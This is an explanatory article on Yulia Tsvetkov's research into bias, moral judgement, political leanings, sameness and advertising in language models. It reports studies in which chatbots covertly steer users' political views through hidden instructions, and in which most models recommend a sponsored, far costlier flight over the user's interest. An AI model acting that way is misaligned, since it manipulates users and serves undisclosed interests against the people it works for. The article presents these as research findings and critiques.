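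To judge a remark properly, annotators may need to know who the speakers are, and researchers may need to know about the annotators' backgrounds. Tsvetkov said it was not clear how to provide this context while protecting people's privacy. She thought researchers could make the task more objective by defining hate speech narrowly, for one community and one type of remark, but the resulting tool might then be of little use anywhere else. She advised working on many smaller problems. She also thought detection could be used for more than removing posts. For example, a program could point out a bias to a writer who meant a remark as a compliment.

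Language models have improved greatly since then. A current model can process a whole discussion and a forum's rules before classifying a remark, which should help with context. Someone still has to decide whose sense of offence it should follow, and giving it more information about the speakers reduces their privacy.

### Reviewing the ethics of research

Research on these subjects can itself do harm, and some NLP conferences ask reviewers to flag papers that need a separate ethics review. Tsvetkov was an ethics reviewer before becoming a co-chair of the ACL's ethics committee, and in 2022 she thought the biggest problem was that nobody had trained the reviewers. They flagged papers without serious problems and missed others that had them. Potts suggested that a paper on microaggressions was almost certain to face scrutiny, while one on military uses of NLP might pass without any. Tsvetkov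 agreed that people who work on ethics get the most scrutiny, while careless authors often escape it.

She was also sceptical of checklists, which conferences use to make authors consider the effects of their work. She thought they let authors treat ethics as bureaucracy and lose sight of why they are writing about it. Her committee had not found an easy replacement. Its three chairs often disagreed, including about whether ethical standards differ between cultures.

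Her own remedy was a homework assignment in her course on computational ethics. She chose papers that the NeurIPS conference had accepted but flagged for ethics review, and hid the authors' discussions of ethics. Students wrote their own reviews, then compared them with the official ones and the authors' replies. They still found problems that the authors had not addressed. Tsvetkov included her own papers with the names removed, and admitted that the feedback was not easy to hear. She estimated that each run of the course trained 30 or 40 new reviewers. Potts pointed out that students should also see unflagged papers, since reviewers have to learn which ones to flag, and Tsvetkov agreed.

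She did not expect any paper to be ethically perfect. She said critics of biased programs could write their papers only because somebody had built the programs first.

### Delphi

She made a similar argument for Delphi, a program that gives moral judgements on everyday situations. It labels killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle put it online in October 2021. Yejin Choi led the project, and according to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), Liwei Jiang led the program's design and development.

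Visitors soon got Delphi to produce racist and sexist judgements, as Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* recounts, and within days the website carried a disclaimer. Tsvetkov told Potts and Lim that Delphi was imperfect but that the attacks on it were disproportionate. She argued that language models make moral decisions whether or not anyone intends them to, and that the Delphi paper was one of the first in which researchers openly admitted this. She also agreed with Potts that punishing a team for letting the public test its system would make the next team more secretive. She was not a neutral observer, since she and Choi advise students together.

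The critics' main objection was to the task itself. They published a first version of their case, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), the month after Delphi's release. In the final version, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, called any such model "unsafe at any accuracy". Their argument has four main parts:

- **The data are poor.** Delphi learned from short descriptions that leave out most of the context. Some of the judgements are not even moral ones, such as that it is bad to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy.
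- **An average opinion is not a system of ethics.** At best, Delphi can imitate the people who supplied its data, at the time they supplied it. People work out their ethics through debate and dissent, which an average leaves out.
- **Delphi prescribes.** Its developers called it a description of people's moral views. But a program that answers "it's wrong" is telling the user how to behave, whatever its developers intended.
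- **Nobody is accountable.** A program can't take responsibility for its judgements, and people can't argue with it as they can with each other.

Tsvetkov's defence does not fully answer this. If language models already make hidden moral decisions, that is a good reason to study those decisions but a weaker reason to build a program that issues verdicts. The critics accepted that such data might help describe what a population believes.

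Tsvetkov later co-authored the journal article on Delphi, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). The article describes Delphi more cautiously, as a system that predicts the moral judgements of US participants. Delphi learned from 1.7 million judgements, mostly by educated white Americans, and the article acknowledges Delphi's pervasive biases and limited cultural awareness. On new examples, Delphi matched the annotators' judgements 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. However, Delphi had the advantage of training on judgements from the same collection, and the critics reject agreement with annotators as a measure.

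The same doubt applies to tests of newer models. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models and found that the tests mostly checked whether a model agreed with people about carefully prepared scenarios. They warned that such tests may not measure the moral reasoning a model needs in real use. Jiang and colleagues now propose combining judgements learned from the public with explicit principles that can correct shared prejudices, an idea they take from the philosopher John Rawls.

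## What has her group found about bias and sameness in language models, and what safeguards does she favour?

Tsvetkov's group has traced how political opinions in a language model's pretraining data carry over into programs built on the model, such as hate-speech detectors. It has also tested whether opinions in a chatbot's answers influence its users.

### Political leanings

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) began by measuring the political leanings of 14 language models, from BERT, which Google released in 2018, to GPT-4. Tsvetkov was the last author of the paper, which won an award. The researchers used the Political Compass, an online questionnaire whose 62 statements include the claim that a mother's first duty is to be a homemaker. It gives scores from −10 to 10 on an economic scale (left to right) and a social one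 (libertarian to authoritarian).

BERT and similar models can't hold a conversation, so the researchers gave them each statement followed by "I … with this statement" and added up the probabilities the models gave to filling the gap with words such as "agree" and "support". They did the same for words such as "disagree" and "oppose". If the first total exceeded the second by more than 0.3, the result counted as strong agreement. Models that could write gave ten answers to each statement, and a second program judged whether the answers agreed with the statement.

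The models were spread across all four quarters of the map. BERT and similar models were generally more authoritarian than the GPT models, perhaps because their training data included more books and less web text.

Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the map is now mainly of historical interest. In the rest of the study, which has dated less, the researchers took RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and trained it further on six collections of text, covering left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning material from both news sites and Reddit. They first removed posts that a classifier judged hateful. Left-leaning text generally moved the model to the left and right-leaning text to the right. Most of the shifts were small, but left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push it to the extremes.

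The researchers then trained the four partisan versions on the same labelled examples to detect hate speech and misinformation. The table gives each version's scores, out of 100, for detecting hate speech against four groups.

| Text used for further training | Black people | LGBTQ+ people | White people | Christians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 89.9 | 90.2 | 86.2 | 87.8 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 89.8 | 90.0 | 85.1 | 87.7 |
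| Right-leaning news | 88.8 | 88.9 | 86.4 | 89.6 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.0 | 88.4 | 86.9 | 87.7 |

The left-leaning versions did better at detecting hate speech against minorities, and the right-leaning ones tended to do better at detecting it against dominant groups. The differences were only a point or two, and there were exceptions, such as the version trained on right-leaning Reddit, which did worst of the four on hate speech against men. On misinformation, left-leaning versions were stricter about right-leaning media and more lenient about outlets such as CNN, and right-leaning versions did the opposite.

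Combining the partisan versions raised the misinformation detection score to 90.9, from 88.6 for the best single version. Combined models often outperform each model alone, so the mix of political views may not explain the gain.

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that most researchers who used the Political Compass forced models to choose one of its set answers. Models gave substantively different answers when they could write freely, and their answers also changed with the method of forcing and the wording of the statement.

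This weakens the 2023 map, though less than it weakens some others, because Feng and colleagues let the GPT models answer freely. The results on hate speech and misinformation don't depend on the questionnaire, because the researchers sorted the training text by its source and then compared the detectors' scores. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the questionnaire as a rough guide, arguing that models lean the same way on different political tests.

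More recent models still lean left on such measures. *Large Means Left* (2025) compared models' positions with the results of the German federal election and found that larger models had a stronger left-leaning bias. Newer models were more likely to express a political bias, and a model's country of origin made no significant difference.

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025), which Tsvetkov wrote with 11 others, argues that no AI system can be fully neutral, because even a moderate answer or a refusal favours some position, and models learn from people who have biases. It recommends approximating neutrality instead, for example by presenting several reasonable views or telling users which way an answer leans, and choosing the method to suit the situation.

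They also asked four models 150 political opinion questions, each worded 20 ways. GPT-4o presented several viewpoints in 99.3% of its answers. Llama 3.3 took a side without saying so in 8.1% of its answers, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 20.8%. So a model may lean left on a questionnaire and still give balanced answers to most ordinary questions. GPT-4o classified the answers, including its own, and a small human check found only 75% agreement. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer versions may behave differently.

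### Effects on users

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chatbot's leanings change what people think. Tsvetkov helped to design the study and write it up. The participants were 299 Americans recruited online, 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats. Each talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. The researchers made the biased versions by adding a hidden instruction to every message, and told participants about the bias only at the end.

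In the first task, participants rated their support for two obscure policies on a seven-point scale, discussed each with the chatbot, and rated them again. Conservatives usually favour one policy, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than an ordinary marriage. Liberals usually favour the other, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, a law on the wildlife trade.

On the conservative policies, Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot had about 2.7 times the odds of a larger shift in the conservative direction compared with Democrats who talked to the neutral one (regression coefficient 0.98, and e^0.98 ≈ 2.7). The liberal chatbot reduced support for these policies in both parties. Republicans who talked to the conservative chatbot hardly changed their views, probably because they already agreed with it.

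The conservative chatbot reduced support for the liberal policies among members of both parties, with coefficients of about 1.4. The liberal chatbot had no more effect than the neutral one, which had unexpectedly moved people to the left.

In the second task, participants played a mayor who had to divide money among four services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and then revised it. The table shows how each service's share of the budget changed, in percentage points, when the chatbot's politics were the opposite of the participant's.

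| Service | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans' services | +5.5 | −1.8 |

All eight changes went in the direction of the chatbot's bias, but only four differed significantly from the changes in the neutral group: education for both parties, veterans' services for Democrats, and public safety for Republicans.

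The three versions used much the same persuasion techniques, such as appeals to values and authority, but framed the budget differently. The conservative chatbot talked more about security and the liberal one more about fairness. Tsvetkov had studied this kind of framing in *Izvestia*.

About 54% of the participants who had a biased chatbot recognised that it was biased, but the researchers found no sign that the chatbot influenced these participants less. People who said they knew more than average about AI were somewhat more resistant, though the effect was clear only for Democrats discussing conservative policies. This is also only a correlation, since the researchers could not assign knowledge at random. They recommended teaching people about AI, which these results support only weakly.

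The experiment shows that a chatbot can change people's opinions in conversations averaging about five messages. It doesn't show whether the change lasts, because the researchers measured opinions immediately afterwards. They also chose policies on which few people had firm views, and instructed the chatbot to take a side. An ordinary chatbot's unintended bias may have a smaller effect.

### Sameness

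Users who distrust one chatbot can try another, but this helps less if all chatbots give similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) set out to measure this similarity in *Artificial Hivemind*. Tsvetkov was one of the paper's ten authors, and the first author, Liwei Jiang, had also led the development of Delphi.

The team collected 26,070 open-ended queries, meaning requests with many possible good answers, from a public record of real conversations with chatbots. More than half asked for creative writing. The researchers chose 100 of the queries and put each one 50 times to more than 70 models. A program then turned every answer into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar content. The researchers compared two answers by the formula

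similarity = a·b / (|a| |b|)

where a and b are the two lists. Identical answers score 1, and answers to unrelated queries scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

When a single model answered the same query repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from rival companies in China and the United States, scored 0.81, and their descriptions of a line of iPhone cases shared whole phrases.

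The team also gathered 31,250 human judgements on 750 single answers and 500 pairs of answers, with 25 people judging each item. People often disagreed about which answer in a pair was better. Reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training, matched people's average ratings less well when people disagreed or when the answers were about equally good. A chatbot trained on such scores might learn to prefer one of several good answers. This is one possible cause of the sameness, but the study did not test causes.

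Tsvetkov told the Allen School in January 2026 that the results raised concerns about groupthink, which could lead to "shared blind spots and correlated errors". She saw implications for AI in science, medicine and education. The study does not show correlated errors directly, since two models can choose the same metaphor and still make different mistakes in a diagnosis.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that unrelated queries are a poor comparison, because any two sensible answers to one question share a subject and much of their vocabulary. Using answers from the original study, they compared pairs that responded to the same query with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. In the original study,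 61% of all pairs scored that high, under a setting meant to increase variety. Some of the sameness therefore remains under the stricter comparison, but much less than the original figures suggested.

It is also unclear whether people would do any better. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and many people might choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that chatbots had written most of the ones they received.

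Their own tests suggest that newer models are no more varied. In 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average similarity within a model was still about 0.8, and 80.5% of the metaphors about time used a river. Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters of metaphors, the river and the weaver. In data from their study, 90.2% of the answers used a river and only 3.3% used weaving, so one idea dominated and many others were rare. In the current version of their paper, they are more cautious and acknowledge that unrelated queries are not a matched baseline.

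The two teams also differed about the remedy. Jiang and colleagues wanted developers to train models differently, so that users would get varied answers without having to ask for them. Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording the prompt already helps. When they asked a model to avoid the obvious metaphor, or to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

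### Adding missing views

Tsvetkov's group had proposed another remedy a year before the Hivemind study. *Modular Pluralism* (2024), with Shangbin Feng as first author and Tsvetkov as last, describes a way to add viewpoints to a large model without retraining it. The researchers trained six small "community models" on the left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from the 2023 study. Each small model comments on the user's question, and the large model can use the comments in three ways:

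- It summarises all of them in one answer, so that the user sees a range of views.
- It picks the comment that best fits a group or value the user has named, and bases its answer on that.
- It estimates the probability of each possible answer after each comment, then averages the results according to the size of each community.

Suppose two communities make up 60% and 40% of a population, and the large model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 after the first comment and 0.2 after the second. The combined probability is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. A model without this step might give only the majority's answer.

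The summaries covered 68.5% more of the relevant values, on average across the models tested, but coverage was still low. ChatGPT's answers reflected only 29% of the values the researchers had listed for each situation, or 38% when they added community models for the cultures of different continents. Picking a fitting comment raised ChatGPT's accuracy in predicting the survey answers of particular American groups from 53.1% to 56.4%.

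Averaging reduced the distance between the models' answers and national opinion surveys by an average of 14.9%. The improvement was greatest for the United States (25.8%) and smallest for Nigeria (9.3%), as one might expect, since the community models had been trained mostly on American text. Adding a community model for African culture reduced the distance for African countries by 6.7%.

The method is useful because it works on models that outsiders cannot retrain. But someone has to decide which communities to include, and the researchers acknowledged that hateful groups could add their own models. The Hivemind results are another reason for caution, because combining models adds little variety if they are too alike. All six community models started from the same small model, although their later training differed.

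### Advertising in chatbots

A company can also bias a chatbot deliberately to make money. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which Tsvetkov co-wrote, examines what models do when the company's interests conflict with the user's. In one test, a model had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much. The instructions gently encouraged the model to favour the sponsor. According to a summary by Goodie, an AI marketing company, 18 of 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

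*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports a similar result for ten open-source models. It also describes a defence, a short request that users can add themselves, though this protects only those who suspect they need it. The best of four such requests cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in those models and to zero in two OpenAI models.

### Oversight

Tsvetkov made her main public comments on oversight in the May 2022 interview with Potts and Lim, six months before ChatGPT was released. She thought university review boards, which check research on human participants, were the wrong body to oversee language models. She did not consider these models the most dangerous thing in the field. She thought restrictive policies were less urgent than controlling what models write and making them interpretable, so that people can understand why they produce a given answer.

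The persuasion experiment illustrates her point about review boards. The University of Washington's board exempted it as a benign intervention, although the researchers deceived the participants. The exemption may have been reasonable for 299 people who learned the truth at the end, but it does not address the risk to millions of people who use a biased chatbot.

Her preference for technical work over policy is harder to defend, because companies can ignore research. A method for controlling a model's output also helps whoever controls the model. Fisher and colleagues made GPT-3.5 partisan using only hidden instructions, and a company that earns money from sponsored flights has little reason to stop its chatbot from recommending them.

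Fisher and colleagues, including Tsvetkov, made much the same objection in a 2025 paper on political neutrality. They warned that self-governance might not be enough, because developers' incentives may not match the public good and a few large companies hold most of the power. They proposed a "political nutrition label" to tell users about a model's leanings and their likely sources. They also thought governments could promote transparency and competition, but warned that badly designed rules could stifle competition or violate companies' right to free speech. This position is more favourable to regulation than Tsvetkov's comments in 2022, though she may not share every view in a paper with 12 authors.

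*Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) notes that Senator Edward Markey has introduced a bill that would ban chatbot advertising to minors. The paper's economic model suggests that a moderate cap on advertising can improve what some users get, but that a tighter one also reduces the revenue that pays for better answers.

Tsvetkov does not appear to have commented publicly on the bill. She also seems to have taken no public position on extreme AI risks, such as human extinction, or on whether developers should pause their work.
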